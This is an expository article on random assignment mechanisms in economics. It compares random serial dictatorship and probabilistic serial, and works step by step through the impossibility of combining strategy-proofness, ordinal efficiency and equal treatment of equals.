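# Strategy-Proofness and Efficiency in Random Assignment: Impossibility Theorems, Hybrid Mechanisms and Rank-Efficient Mechanisms

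## The random assignment problem and the properties a designer can ask for

Random assignment means distributing indivisible objects among people by lottery, using only each person's ranking of the objects and no money. Universities fill dormitory rooms this way, and housing authorities, school districts and employers with too few parking spaces face the same problem. Economists also call it the house allocation problem, or one-sided matching, because only the people have preferences.

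A *mechanism* is the rule that turns the submitted rankings into a lottery. Its designer wants people to have no reason to lie about their rankings and no wish to trade after seeing the result. The designer also wants two people who submit the same ranking to have the same chances of getting each object. Much of the theory of random assignment studies how severely these goals conflict.

### Agents, objects and tables of probabilities

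The basic model has $n$ agents and $n$ objects. Each agent ranks all the objects from best to worst without ties, receives exactly one object, and cares only about that object. When the numbers of agents and objects differ, Katta and Sethuraman (2004), in *A solution to the random assignment problem over the complete domain*, add dummy objects or dummy agents to make them equal. The agents' true rankings are private, so the mechanism can use only the reported ones.

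A ranking does not show how much more an agent wants one object than another, but designers settle for rankings because people can supply them. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) first posed the random assignment problem in *The Efficient Allocation of Individuals to Positions*. In their solution, agents report numerical values, though they conceded that people might not find it worth their time to work out accurate ones.

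Designers use lotteries because no deterministic assignment can treat equals equally. If two agents submit the same ranking, one of them must get an object that both prefer to the other's. *Strategy-Proof and Minimally Wasteful Random Assignment* (Basteck and Ehlers, 2026) points out that when all agents share a favourite object, a deterministic assignment can be fair only if nobody gets that object.

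The outcome of a mechanism is therefore a *random assignment*, a table with a row for each agent and a column for each object. The entry $p_{ij}$ is the probability that agent $i$ receives object $j$. Each row and each column sums to one because every agent receives exactly one object and every object goes to exactly one agent.

### From a table to a lottery

The organiser still has to turn the table into a definite assignment. Drawing each agent's object separately could give two agents the same object, and drawing for one agent after another means correcting all the later probabilities after every draw. Garrett Birkhoff proved in 1946, and John von Neumann proved again in 1953, that every table of probabilities whose rows and columns sum to one is a weighted average of definite assignments. Some lottery over definite assignments therefore reproduces the table exactly.

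Hylland and Zeckhauser describe a way to run such a lottery. Take three agents X, Y and Z and this table:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Y | 0 | 5/6 | 1/6 |
| Z | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The organiser starts at any entry strictly between zero and one, moves along the row to another such entry, then along the column to another, and keeps alternating until the path closes into a loop. One loop here runs from X's chance of b to X's chance of c, down to Y's chance of c, across to Y's chance of b, and back to the start. The organiser then lowers every other entry on the loop and raises the rest by the same amount, which leaves all row and column sums unchanged. Either X's b and Y's c fall by 1/6, which takes both to zero, or X's c and Y's b fall by 1/3, which takes X's c to zero. The organiser picks the first shift with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3,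 so that the expected change in every entry is zero.

Each step turns at least one more entry into a zero, so the procedure ends in a definite assignment. In the resulting lottery for this table, X, Y and Z receive a, b, c respectively with probability 1/2; c, b, a with probability 1/3; and b, c, a with probability 1/6. Theorists can therefore work with tables and leave the draw to the end. Only one lottery produces this table, but many tables can be produced by several different lotteries, which matters for efficiency.

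### Comparing two lotteries

An agent's ranking of the objects tells us only some of its preferences between lotteries. The ranking is enough when one lottery *stochastically dominates* the other, meaning that for every $k$, it gives the agent at least as high a chance of receiving one of its top $k$ objects.

Suppose an agent ranks a above b above c, and write a lottery as the agent's chances of getting each object, in that order. The lottery (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) dominates (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) because it gives a higher chance of the top object, 1/2 rather than 1/4, and the same 3/4 chance of one of the top two. Neither (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) nor (2/5, 3/5, 0) dominates the other. The first gives a higher chance of the top object, but it gives only a 3/4 chance of one of the top two, which the second guarantees. If the agent values the objects at 10, 9 and 0, its expected value is 7.25 from the first lottery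 and 9.4 from the second, so it prefers the second. If it values them at 10, 1 and 0, the expected values are 5.25 and 4.6, so it prefers the first.

The link to expected utility is exact. Let $u_1 > u_2 > \dots > u_n$ be the agent's values for its first choice, second choice and so on, let $p_k$ be its chance of its $k$-th choice, and let $F_k$ be its chance of one of its top $k$. Then

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} p_k u_k \;=\; u_n + \sum_{k=1}^{n-1} (u_k - u_{k+1})\,F_k .$$

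Because every gap $u_k - u_{k+1}$ is positive, a lottery whose $F_k$ is at least as large as another's at every $k$ has at least as high an expected utility. If its $F_k$ is smaller at even one $k$, its expected utility is lower under a utility function with a large enough gap at that $k$. So one lottery dominates another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every utility function that fits the ranking.

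### Honest reports and fair chances

Hylland and Zeckhauser studied the problem partly because of a housing lottery at Harvard College. In 1977 Harvard began to fill its upperclass houses by going through the freshmen in random order and placing each one in his or her first-choice house if it still had room. Administrators turned to second choices only after going through all the first choices. A student whose favourite house was popular had reason to list a less popular second favourite first, giving up a small chance of the best house for a much better chance of the next. Harvard administrators believed that many students did so.

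A mechanism is *strategy-proof* if the lottery from a truthful ranking stochastically dominates the lottery from any false one, whatever the other agents report. By the equation above, reporting truthfully then maximises an agent's expected utility for every utility function consistent with its ranking. Participants therefore don't need to predict what others will do. Mennle and Seuken (2014), in *Partial Strategyproofness*, give this as a main reason the property is popular, along with the fact that it lets the designer predict behaviour firmly.

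A mechanism is *weakly strategy-proof* if no false ranking yields a different lottery that stochastically dominates the truthful one. Unlike strategy-proofness, this allows a lie to yield a lottery that dominance cannot compare with the truthful one. Suppose honesty gives an agent its first, second and third choices with probabilities (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), and some lie gives (2/5, 3/5, 0). The mechanism is not strategy-proof, because an agent with values of 10, 9 and 0 would lie. Weak strategy-proofness permits this, since an agent with values of 10, 1 and 0 would not. The weak property still rules out some mechanisms. Mennle and Seuken describe one that gives an agent the object it lists first with probability 1/3 and the one it lists second with probability 2/3. Any agent facing it gains by swapping its top two objects, whatever its utilities.

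The minimal fairness requirement is *equal treatment of equals*, which means that agents who report the same ranking receive the same probabilities. A stronger requirement, *envy-freeness*, is that each agent's lottery stochastically dominates every other agent's lottery according to that agent's own ranking. Envy-freeness implies equal treatment of equals because, when two agents report the same ranking, their lotteries can dominate each other only if they are identical.

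### Degrees of efficiency

A deterministic assignment is efficient if no rearrangement makes someone better off without making anyone worse off. This definition extends to lotteries in more than one way.

The least demanding form of efficiency is *ex-post efficiency*. A random assignment is ex-post efficient if the organiser can run the lottery so that, whatever the outcome, no mutually beneficial trade remains after people receive their objects.

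*Ordinal efficiency* applies the efficiency test before the draw, when agents hold only probabilities. Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2001) defined it in *A new solution to the random assignment problem*. A random assignment is ordinally efficient if no other random assignment is at least as good for every agent by stochastic dominance and different for some agent. Ordinal efficiency implies ex-post efficiency, because if a lottery sometimes produced an assignment that agents could all improve on by trading, the organiser could replace it with the result of the trade. The new random assignment would be at least as good for every agent and better for some.

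*Rank efficiency* compares random assignments by their *rank distributions*. A rank distribution lists the expected numbers of agents who receive their first choice, their second choice and so on, which is roughly what school districts publish when they announce results. A random assignment is rank-efficient if no other random assignment has a rank distribution that stochastically dominates its own. Featherstone (2011), in *A rank-based refinement of ordinal efficiency and a new (but familiar) class*, introduced the idea and showed that it implies ordinal efficiency. This is because the rank distribution is the sum of the agents' individual chances of receiving each choice, so any change that improves some agents' chances by stochastic dominance and harms nobody's also improves the rank distribution.

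An ordinally efficient assignment need not be rank-efficient, as Featherstone's example shows. Five agents have these top two choices: agent 1 wants a then e, agent 2 a then b, agent 3 b then c, agent 4 c then d, and agent 5 d then e. If agent 1 gets a, the other four can each get their second choice. No trade improves on this, because agent 1 will not give up a. If agent 1 gets e instead, the other four all get their first choice. Both assignments are ordinally efficient, but only the second is rank-efficient. To prefer it, a designer has to count one agent's step from first to second choice as worth no more than anybody else's, a comparison between people that ordinal efficiency avoids.

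None of these standards takes into account how strongly people prefer one object to another. In an example from Hylland and Zeckhauser, three people rank jobs A, B and C in the same order. Two of them value the jobs at 100, 10 and 0, and the third at 100, 80 and 0. A mechanism that uses only rankings and treats equals equally must give each person each job with probability 1/3, for expected utilities of 36⅔, 36⅔ and 60. If the third person took B for certain and the other two tossed a coin for A and C, the expected utilities would be 50, 50 and 80. A lottery is *ex-ante efficient* if no other lottery would raise someone's expected utility without lowering anyone else's. A designer who collects only rankings cannot identify the gain in this example, because all three people submit the same ranking.

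### Random serial dictatorship

*Random serial dictatorship* (RSD), or random priority, puts the agents in a uniformly random order and lets each take its favourite remaining object. It is strategy-proof because an agent's report does not affect which objects remain at its turn, and reporting truthfully gets it the best of them. This holds for every order and therefore for the average over orders. RSD is also ex-post efficient. The first agent has its favourite object and will not trade, the second could gain only by trading with the first, and each later agent could likewise gain only from agents ahead of it. Equal treatment of equals follows from the uniform draw.

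RSD is not envy-free. Connor, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Random Serial Dictatorship is $\sqrt{2}$-Envy-Free*, found the contrary claim in a 2023 version of Wikipedia's article on the mechanism. Suppose X ranks the objects a, b, c, Y ranks them b, a, c, and Z ranks them a, c, b. RSD then produces the three-agent table above. X receives a or b with probability 2/3, while Y receives b with probability 5/6. If X likes b almost as much as a and has no use for c, it would prefer Y's lottery, which is worth nearly 5/4 as much to it as its own. Copying Y's ranking would not help X, because X would then compete with Y for b. Connor and colleagues proved that under RSD, no agent values another's lottery at more than $\sqrt{2}$ (about 1.41) times its own, and earlier examples by other researchers show that no smaller bound holds.

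Efficiency can also be lost with only four agents. In the example that Bogomolnaia and Moulin made standard, the ranking of agents 1 and 2 is a, b, c, d, while that of agents 3 and 4 is b, a, d, c. Agent 1 is equally likely to hold each place in the order.

- If agent 1 chooses first, it takes a.
- If it chooses second, the agent before it is agent 2 with probability 1/3. Agent 2 takes a, and agent 1 is left with b. Otherwise agent 3 or 4 has taken b, and agent 1 takes a.
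- If it chooses third, a and b are both gone, because nobody takes c or d while either of them remains. Agent 1 takes c.
- If it chooses last, the agent just before it is agent 2 with probability 1/3. Agent 2 takes c and leaves d. Otherwise agent 3 or 4 takes d and leaves c.

Agent 1's chance of a is therefore 1/4 + (1/4)(2/3) = 5/12, and its chance of b is (1/4)(1/3) = 1/12. The same calculation gives 5/12 for c and 1/12 for d. Agent 2 has the same probabilities as agent 1, and agents 3 and 4 have them with a and b swapped and c and d swapped.

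| RSD | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents 1 and 2 | 5/12 | 1/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 |
| Agents 3 and 4 | 1/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 | 5/12 |

### Probabilistic serial

*Probabilistic serial* (PS) treats each object as one unit of probability and lets the agents "eat" it. From time 0 to time 1, every agent eats from its best remaining object, all at the same speed. When an object runs out, the agents eating it move to their next best remaining object. At time 1 each agent has eaten one unit in total, and the amount it ate of each object is its probability of receiving that object.

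On the four-agent profile, agents 1 and 2 start by eating a, while agents 3 and 4 start by eating b. Each object has two eaters, so both run out at time 1/2. Each agent's second choice is now gone (b for agents 1 and 2, a for agents 3 and 4), so agents 1 and 2 move on to c, and agents 3 and 4 move on to d. These objects run out at time 1.

| PS | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents 1 and 2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
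| Agents 3 and 4 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

Agent 1's chance of its top object rises from 5/12 under RSD to 1/2. Its chance of one of its top two is 1/2 under both mechanisms, and its chance of one of its top three rises from 11/12 to 1. PS is better for it by stochastic dominance, with a gain in expected utility of

$$\tfrac{1}{12}\big(u(a)-u(b)\big) + \tfrac{1}{12}\big(u(c)-u(d)\big),$$

which is positive for every utility function that fits the ranking. The other three agents gain in the same way.

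PS is always envy-free. As long as any of an agent's top $k$ objects remains, the agent is eating one of them, and nobody eats faster, so no other agent can collect more of that set. PS is also ordinally efficient. Suppose agent 1 had some probability of b but preferred a, and agent 3 had some of a but preferred b, so both would gain by trading. Then agent 1 started on b only after a had run out, and agent 3 started on a only after b had run out, which is impossible. Longer chains of trades are ruled out for the same reason. PS is not strategy-proof, but it is weakly strategy-proof.

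### The trade that random serial dictatorship leaves undone

Under RSD, agents 1 and 2 each have a 1/12 chance of b but prefer a, while agents 3 and 4 each have a 1/12 chance of a but prefer b. Agents 1 and 2 also each have a 1/12 chance of d but prefer c, while agents 3 and 4 each have a 1/12 chance of c but prefer d. Both pairs would therefore gladly swap these chances, and making both swaps turns the RSD table into the PS table.

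The agents cannot make these trades after the draw. Agent 1 gets b only when agent 2 chooses first and agent 1 second. Agents 3 and 4 are then left with c and d, so neither has anything agent 1 wants. A trading partner for agent 1 exists only in orders where agents 3 and 4 choose first.

In *Ordinal Efficiency and Dominated Sets of Assignments*, Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez study how a mixture of efficient assignments can be inefficient, and one of their examples uses this same profile. The order 1, 2, 3, 4 gives the assignment (a, b, d, c), where the objects are listed for agents 1 to 4 in turn, and the order 3, 4, 1, 2 gives (c, d, b, a). Both assignments are efficient. But a coin toss between them has the same table as a coin toss between (a, d, b, c) and (c, b, d, a), which are both inefficient because agents 2 and 4 would like to swap objects in each. After those swaps, the coin toss is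 between (a, c, b, d) and (c, a, d, b), which is a lottery for the PS table.

A table can be dominated even when there is no hidden inefficient lottery of this kind. Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez also constructed a five-agent case in which only one lottery produces the table and that lottery contains only efficient assignments, yet another table dominates. Agent 1 holds half of a, agent 2 half of b and agent 3 half of c, and each would gain if the three traded these shares in a cycle. In general, a designer has to test sets of assignments together, because they showed that a lottery is ordinally efficient exactly when no set of the assignments it may produce is jointly dominated, in a sense they define, by another set.

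Serial dictatorship produces the PS table if a coin toss decides between the orders 1, 3, 2, 4 and 2, 4, 1, 3, but this pair of orders is right only for these rankings. To repair RSD this way, a designer would have to choose the orders based on the reported rankings. An agent could then influence its own place in the queue. The argument for RSD's strategy-proofness would no longer apply, because it assumes that the organiser fixes the probabilities of the orders before anyone submits a ranking.

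### Where the problem came from

In 1979, Hylland and Zeckhauser proposed a simulated market. Each person reports a numerical value for every position and receives a budget of artificial money. A computer then finds prices at which total demand for probability shares matches the places available, and buys each person the best lottery their budget allows. The outcome is ex-ante efficient. Truthful reporting is each person's best strategy as long as no one can noticeably change the prices, but in a small group someone may be able to. In their three-person example, someone with true values of 100, 60 and 0 raises her expected utility from 53.3 to 55.0 by reporting 77.46 instead of 60. David Gale conjectured that no mechanism of this kind could be strategy-proof, efficient and fair at once, and Lin Zhou proved the conjecture in 1990.

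According to Katta and Sethuraman, researchers looked for something simpler because the market solution required so much information and computation. RSD, already common in practice, was the natural candidate. Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez (1998), in *Random Serial Dictatorship and the Core from Random Endowments in House Allocation*, compared it with a procedure in which agents receive random objects and then trade them. Each agent points to the owner of its favourite remaining object, every cycle of agents exchanges objects and leaves, and the rest repeat the process. The two procedures produce the same probability distribution over assignments. Carroll (2013), in *A General Equivalence Theorem for Allocation of Indivisible Objects*, notes that Donald Knuth had also discovered this result, and that Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez offered it as a further justification for using RSD. But the result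 also has a drawback for RSD. In the four-agent example, the agents needed to trade probabilities of receiving objects, so trading the objects themselves after a random hand-out recovers none of the loss.

Hervé Crès and Hervé Moulin introduced PS for scheduling jobs with deadlines, where all agents rank the time slots alike and PS dominates RSD. Bogomolnaia and Moulin extended it to arbitrary strict rankings in 2001. In the same paper, they proved that with four or more agents, no mechanism can combine strategy-proofness, ordinal efficiency and equal treatment of equals.

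## Why strategy-proofness, ordinal efficiency and equal treatment cannot be combined

Bogomolnaia and Moulin's theorem describes the same conflict as Gale's conjecture, but for mechanisms in which people report only rankings rather than numerical values.

### Zhou's theorem on mechanisms that ask for values

Zhou (1990), in *On a conjecture by Gale about one-sided matching problems*, proved the conjecture. With three or more agents, no mechanism has all of these properties, even if agents report a numerical value for every object:

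- Reporting true values maximises an agent's expected utility, whatever the others report.
- The outcome is ex-ante efficient.
- Agents who report the same values receive the same expected utility.

Gale had asked for equal treatment of equals. Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (2016) point out in *Proving the Incompatibility of Efficiency and Strategyproofness via SMT Solving* that Zhou's fairness requirement is weaker, because two different lotteries can have the same expected utility.

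An ex-ante efficient mechanism has to respond to how strongly agents prefer one object to another, and agents can misstate this. In Hylland and Zeckhauser's market, for example, one person in a group of three gained by overstating the value of her second choice.

Zhou's theorem adds little for a designer who collects only rankings, because Hylland and Zeckhauser's example of three people and three jobs already shows that ex-ante efficiency is unattainable in that case. The designer can still aim for ordinal efficiency, which excludes only the losses they can detect from the rankings alone.

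### Bogomolnaia and Moulin's theorem on rankings

Bogomolnaia and Moulin showed that this hope fails too:

> With four or more agents, no mechanism that uses only rankings is strategy-proof, ordinally efficient and equal in its treatment of equals.

Ex-ante efficiency implies ordinal efficiency, since a change that every agent prefers by stochastic dominance also raises expected utilities. The theorem therefore assumes a weaker form of efficiency than Zhou's. But it covers only mechanisms that use rankings, and it requires truth-telling to be optimal for every utility function consistent with the agent's ranking.

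Neither theorem follows from the other. Zhou's theorem implies that a strategy-proof mechanism that treats equals equally cannot be ex-ante efficient, but it does not rule out ordinal efficiency.

In the other direction, Brandl and colleagues explain how to turn a mechanism that asks for values into one that asks for rankings. The designer picks one utility function for each ranking and feeds it to the original mechanism whenever an agent submits that ranking. If the original mechanism is strategy-proof and ex-ante efficient, the new one is ordinally efficient but perhaps only weakly strategy-proof. Truth-telling is optimal for an agent whose values match the chosen function, so no lie can yield a different lottery that dominates the truthful one. An agent with other values may still gain by lying. Bogomolnaia and Moulin's theorem does not exclude such a mechanism, since PS is ordinally efficient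 and weakly strategy-proof and treats equals equally.

### Splitting strategy-proofness into three axioms

The definition of strategy-proofness compares an agent's true ranking with every false one, and with four objects there are 23 false rankings. The smallest lie, which swaps two neighbouring objects, is easier to work with. Mennle and Seuken showed that a mechanism is strategy-proof if and only if it satisfies three axioms about such swaps. Suppose an agent ranks a directly above b in its report, then swaps the two while the other agents' reports stay the same.

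- *Swap monotonicity*: either the agent's lottery does not change at all, or its chance of b rises and its chance of a falls.
- *Upper invariance*: its chance of each object ranked above a and b stays the same.
- *Lower invariance*: its chance of each object ranked below a and b stays the same.

To show that strategy-proofness implies the axioms, call the two reports $P$ (a above b) and $P'$ (b above a). Take any $k$ for which the top $k$ objects are the same set in both reports. If $P$ is the agent's true ranking, strategy-proofness requires that reporting $P$ gives at least as high a chance of getting an object in that set as reporting $P'$. If $P'$ is the true ranking, it requires the reverse inequality. The agent's lottery depends on the report and not on the true ranking, so both inequalities apply to the same two lotteries, and the two chances must be equal.

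The top-$k$ sets of $P$ and $P'$ coincide for every $k$ except the one that separates a from b. Subtracting each set's probability from the next set's gives the probability of each object, so every object other than a and b keeps its probability. This establishes upper and lower invariance, and it means that a and b have the same combined probability under both reports. At the one $k$ where the sets differ, strategy-proofness with $P$ as the true ranking implies that a is at least as likely under $P$ as under $P'$. So when the agent moves b up, either nothing changes or b gains exactly what a loses, which is swap monotonicity.

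For the converse, Mennle and Seuken use Gabriel Carroll's 2012 theorem that checking swaps of neighbouring objects is enough to establish strategy-proofness. The converse also has a short direct proof. Any false ranking can be turned into the true one by repeatedly swapping neighbouring objects that are in the wrong order. By the three axioms, each swap either leaves the lottery unchanged or moves probability from an object the agent truly likes less to one it truly likes more. So no swap lowers the agent's chance of getting one of its true top $k$ objects, for any $k$, and the truthful lottery stochastically dominates the false one.

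For deterministic mechanisms, swap monotonicity alone is equivalent to strategy-proofness. With lotteries it is not enough. In an example from Mennle and Seuken, an agent's true ranking is a, b, c, d. Truthfully reporting b above c gives the agent the lottery (0, 1/2, 0, 1/2) over a, b, c and d, and swapping them gives it (1/2, 0, 1/2, 0). The swap makes c more likely and b less likely, as swap monotonicity requires. But it also raises the agent's chance of a from 0 to 1/2, which upper invariance would rule out, and the resulting lottery dominates the truthful one.

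### What ordinal efficiency implies about single entries

The impossibility proof also needs a rule for deriving particular probabilities from ordinal efficiency, called here the *no-trade rule*. If one agent prefers x to y and another prefers y to x, an ordinally efficient table never gives both the first agent a chance of y and the second a chance of x. Otherwise, the two could exchange a small amount of these chances and both gain by stochastic dominance.

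When one agent prefers x to y and all the others prefer y to x, that agent has no chance of getting y. We call this useful special case of the no-trade rule the *odd-one-out rule*. If the agent had some chance of y, the no-trade rule would leave everyone else with no chance of x. The agent would then get x with probability one, which rules out any chance of y.

### The proof with four agents

The proof below is from Mennle and Seuken's *Two New Impossibility Results for the Random Assignment Problem* (2020). It assumes that some mechanism for four agents satisfies upper invariance, lower invariance, ordinal efficiency and equal treatment of equals. It then works out the table that this mechanism must produce at eight preference profiles, and two of these tables contradict each other.

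The notation abcd means the ranking a, b, c, d. Agents 1 and 2 report abcd throughout, while agents 3 and 4 change their reports.

| Profile | Agent 3 | Agent 4 |
|---|---|---|
| I | abcd | abcd |
| II | abcd | abdc |
| III | abcd | adbc |
| IV | abdc | abdc |
| V | abdc | adbc |
| VI | bacd | abcd |
| VII | bacd | adbc |
| VIII | badc | adbc |

**Profile I.** All four rankings are the same, so by equal treatment every entry is 1/4.

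**Profile II** is profile I with c and d swapped in agent 4's ranking. By upper invariance, agent 4's chances of a and b stay at 1/4 each. It is now the only agent that prefers d to c, so by the odd-one-out rule it has no chance of c and must get d with probability 1/2. Agents 1, 2 and 3 share the rest equally.

| Profile II | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents 1, 2 and 3 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
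| Agent 4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |

In **Profile III**, agent 4 swaps b and d. Its chance of a stays at 1/4 by upper invariance, and its chance of c stays at 0 by lower invariance. No other agent prefers d to b, so agent 4 has no chance of b and gets d with probability 3/4. The others again share the rest.

| Profile III | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents 1, 2 and 3 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/12 |
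| Agent 4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 3/4 |

**Profile IV** is profile II with c and d swapped in agent 3's ranking. By upper invariance, agent 3's chances of a and b stay at 1/4 each. Agent 4 has the same ranking as agent 3, so equal treatment gives it the same chances. Agents 1 and 2 split the rest of a and b equally, so each of them also gets 1/4 of each object.

Every agent now has probability 1/2 left to fill with c and d. If agents 3 and 4 had any chance of c, the no-trade rule would leave agents 1 and 2 with no chance of d. Agents 3 and 4 would then each get d with probability 1/2 and have no room for c. So agents 3 and 4 have no chance of c.

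| Profile IV | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents 1 and 2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Agents 3 and 4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |

**Profile V** results from profile III if agent 3 swaps c and d, and upper invariance then keeps agent 3's chances of a and b at 1/4 and 1/3. It also results from profile IV if agent 4 swaps b and d. Upper invariance then keeps agent 4's chance of a at 1/4, and lower invariance keeps its chance of c at 0. Agent 4 is the only agent that prefers d to b, so it has no chance of b and gets d with the remaining probability of 3/4.

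This leaves only 1/4 of d for the other agents. Agent 3's chances of c and d must add up to 1 − 1/4 − 1/3 = 5/12, so its chance of c is at least 5/12 − 1/4 = 1/6. Because agent 3 has some chance of c but prefers d, agents 1 and 2 have no chance of d by the no-trade rule. Agent 3 therefore gets the full 1/4 of d, and its chance of c is exactly 1/6.

| Profile V | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
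| Agents 1 and 2 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 5/12 | 0 |
| Agent 3 | 1/4 | 1/3 | **1/6** | 1/4 |
| Agent 4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 3/4 |

**Profile VI** is profile I with a and b swapped in agent 3's ranking. By lower invariance, agent 3's chances of c and d each stay at 1/4. It is the only agent that prefers b to a, so it gets a with probability 0 and b with probability 1/2.

| Profile VI | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
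| Agents 1, 2 and 4 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Agent 3 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

**Profile VII.** Agent 3 can reach this profile from profile III by swapping a and b in its ranking. By lower invariance, its chances of c and d stay at 1/3 and 1/12. Since nobody else prefers b to a, agent 3 has no chance of a, so its chance of b is the remaining 7/12.

Agent 4 can reach the same profile from profile VI by moving d up past c and then past b. Object a stays above every swapped pair, so by upper invariance agent 4's chance of a stays at 1/3. Only agent 4 prefers d to b or to c, so it has no chance of b or c and gets d with probability 2/3.

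| Profile VII | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents 1 and 2 | 1/3 | 5/24 | 1/3 | 1/8 |
| Agent 3 | 0 | 7/12 | 1/3 | 1/12 |
| Agent 4 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |

**Profile VIII** is profile VII with c and d swapped in agent 3's ranking. By upper invariance, agent 3 still gets a with probability 0 and b with probability 7/12.

To find agent 4's chance of a in profile VIII, we first have agent 3 swap c and d in profile VI. Agent 3 still has no chance of a, and the other three agents still have identical rankings, so each of them gets a with probability 1/3. Agent 4 then moves d up to second place, which gives profile VIII and leaves its chance of a at 1/3. Agent 4 is the only agent that prefers d to b, so it has no chance of b.

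Agents 1 and 2 share the rest of a and b, which gives each of them 1/3 of a and 5/24 of b. Each has 11/24 left for c and d. If they had some chance of d, the no-trade rule would give agents 3 and 4 no chance of c, because both prefer d to c. Agents 1 and 2 would then have to take 1/2 of c each, which is more than the 11/24 each has left. So they have no chance of d, and each gets c with probability 11/24. That leaves 1/12 of c for agents 3 and 4 together.

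| Profile VIII | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents 1 and 2 | 1/3 | 5/24 | 11/24 | 0 |
| Agent 3 | 0 | 7/12 | **at most 1/12** | at least 1/3 |
| Agent 4 | 1/3 | 0 | at most 1/12 | at least 7/12 |

**The contradiction.** If agent 3 swaps b and a in profile VIII, its report changes from badc to abdc, and the result is profile V. Object c ranks below the swapped pair, so by lower invariance agent 3's chance of c must be the same in both profiles. But it is 1/6 in profile V and at most 1/12 in profile VIII. No mechanism can meet all the requirements. (Mennle and Seuken's text has "upper invariance" at this last step, which is a slip for lower invariance.)

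### More than four agents

The contradiction also holds with more than four agents. Suppose we add an agent 5 and an object e, which agent 5 ranks first and the other four rank last. Agent 5 must then get e for certain. Otherwise, some other agent would have a chance of getting e, agent 5 would have a chance of getting one of the other objects, and both would gain by trading these chances. This leaves a, b, c and d for agents 1 to 4, so every step of the proof still holds. We can add further agents and objects in the same way.

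### Which parts of strategy-proofness the proof needs

The argument from the eight profiles does not use swap monotonicity, so Mennle and Seuken proved a stronger result than the original theorem. With four or more agents, no mechanism satisfies upper invariance, lower invariance, ordinal efficiency and equal treatment of equals together.

Chun and Yun (2019), in *Upper-contour strategy-proofness in the probabilistic assignment problem*, reached the same result with a different proof. They combined the two invariance axioms into one condition. If two reports rank the same set of objects at the top, the agent's total probability of getting an object from that set must be the same under both. For an agent with a given true ranking of four objects, checking this condition takes 13 probability comparisons, while checking full strategy-proofness takes 69. Their proof goes through fourteen numbered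 profiles and reaches a contradiction, because one agent's probabilities add up to 25/24 instead of 1.

The condition is weak enough to permit some odd mechanisms. In one of Chun and Yun's examples, an agent with the true ranking c, b, a gets c or a with probability 1/2 each. If it reports c, a, b instead, it still gets c with probability 1/2, but gets b or a with probability 1/4 each. Moving b down the ranking makes b more likely, so the agent gains by lying whatever its utilities. Even if a designer tolerated perverse responses like this one, no mechanism satisfying both invariance axioms could achieve ordinal efficiency and equal treatment.

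If lower invariance is given up, the remaining requirements are compatible, because PS satisfies swap monotonicity, upper invariance, ordinal efficiency and equal treatment. Mennle and Seuken based partial strategy-proofness, their relaxation of strategy-proofness, on the first two. It is less clear whether giving up upper invariance instead would help. Chun and Yun left open whether any mechanism combines lower invariance with ordinal efficiency and equal treatment of equals, although they and Mennle and Seuken each ruled it out under additional requirements.

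Both proofs also work when the designer knows that preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning that the objects lie along a line and each agent likes an object less the farther it is from their favourite in either direction. Floors of a building might be an example. Chun and Yun's proof uses only the rankings abcd, bacd, bcad and bcda, which are all single-peaked along the line a, b, c, d. The five rankings in the eight-profile proof are all single-peaked along the line c, b, a, d. The conflict therefore remains even if the designer can rule out all other rankings in advance.

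### What happens when a designer drops one requirement

Each pair of the three requirements is achievable. Comparing known mechanisms with the tables in the proof reveals where each of them gives way.

A serial dictatorship with a fixed order lacks equal treatment. It departs from the proof at profile I, where the order 1, 2, 3, 4 gives a to agent 1 and d to agent 4 for certain, although their rankings are identical. The mechanism is strategy-proof, like RSD, and it is also ordinally efficient. This is because agent 1 gets its favourite object for certain, so any table that is at least as good for everyone must also give agent 1 that object for certain. The same reasoning applies to agent 2 and the remaining objects, and so on down the order.

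RSD restores equal treatment by drawing the order at random, but it is not ordinally efficient. It produces the tables above at profiles I, II and III. At profile IV, agents 1 and 2 prefer c to d, while agents 3 and 4 prefer d to c. In 2 of the 24 orders, agents 1 and 2 choose first and agent 4 chooses third, which leaves agent 3 with c. Agent 3 therefore has a 1/12 chance of c, but ordinal efficiency requires this chance to be 0. By the same count, agent 1 has a 1/12 chance of d, so both agents would gain by trading these chances.

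PS agrees with the proof for one more profile. At profile V, all four agents eat a until time 1/4. Agents 1, 2 and 3 then eat b until time 7/12, while agent 4 eats d. Next, agents 1 and 2 eat c while agents 3 and 4 eat d, which runs out at time 11/12. All four then eat c until time 1. Agent 4 therefore gets c with probability 1/12, but at profile IV, where it ranked b above d, that probability was 0. Swapping b and d changed agent 4's chance of c, which it ranks below both, and this violates lower invariance.

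This gives agent 4 a reason to lie. Suppose its true ranking is adbc and it values a, d, b and c at 10, 9, 8 and 0.

| Agent 4's report under PS | a | d | b | c | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adbc (true) | 1/4 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/12 | 8.5 |
| abdc (false) | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 9.0 |

By claiming to prefer b, agent 4 gets a share of b before it runs out and then enough of d to avoid c altogether. If agent 4 valued b at only 3, lying would reduce its expected utility to 7.75, and it would do better to tell the truth.

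### Why three agents are an exception

With three agents, RSD meets all three requirements. It is strategy-proof, ex-post efficient and treats equals equally for any number of agents, and with three agents every ex-post efficient random assignment is also ordinally efficient.

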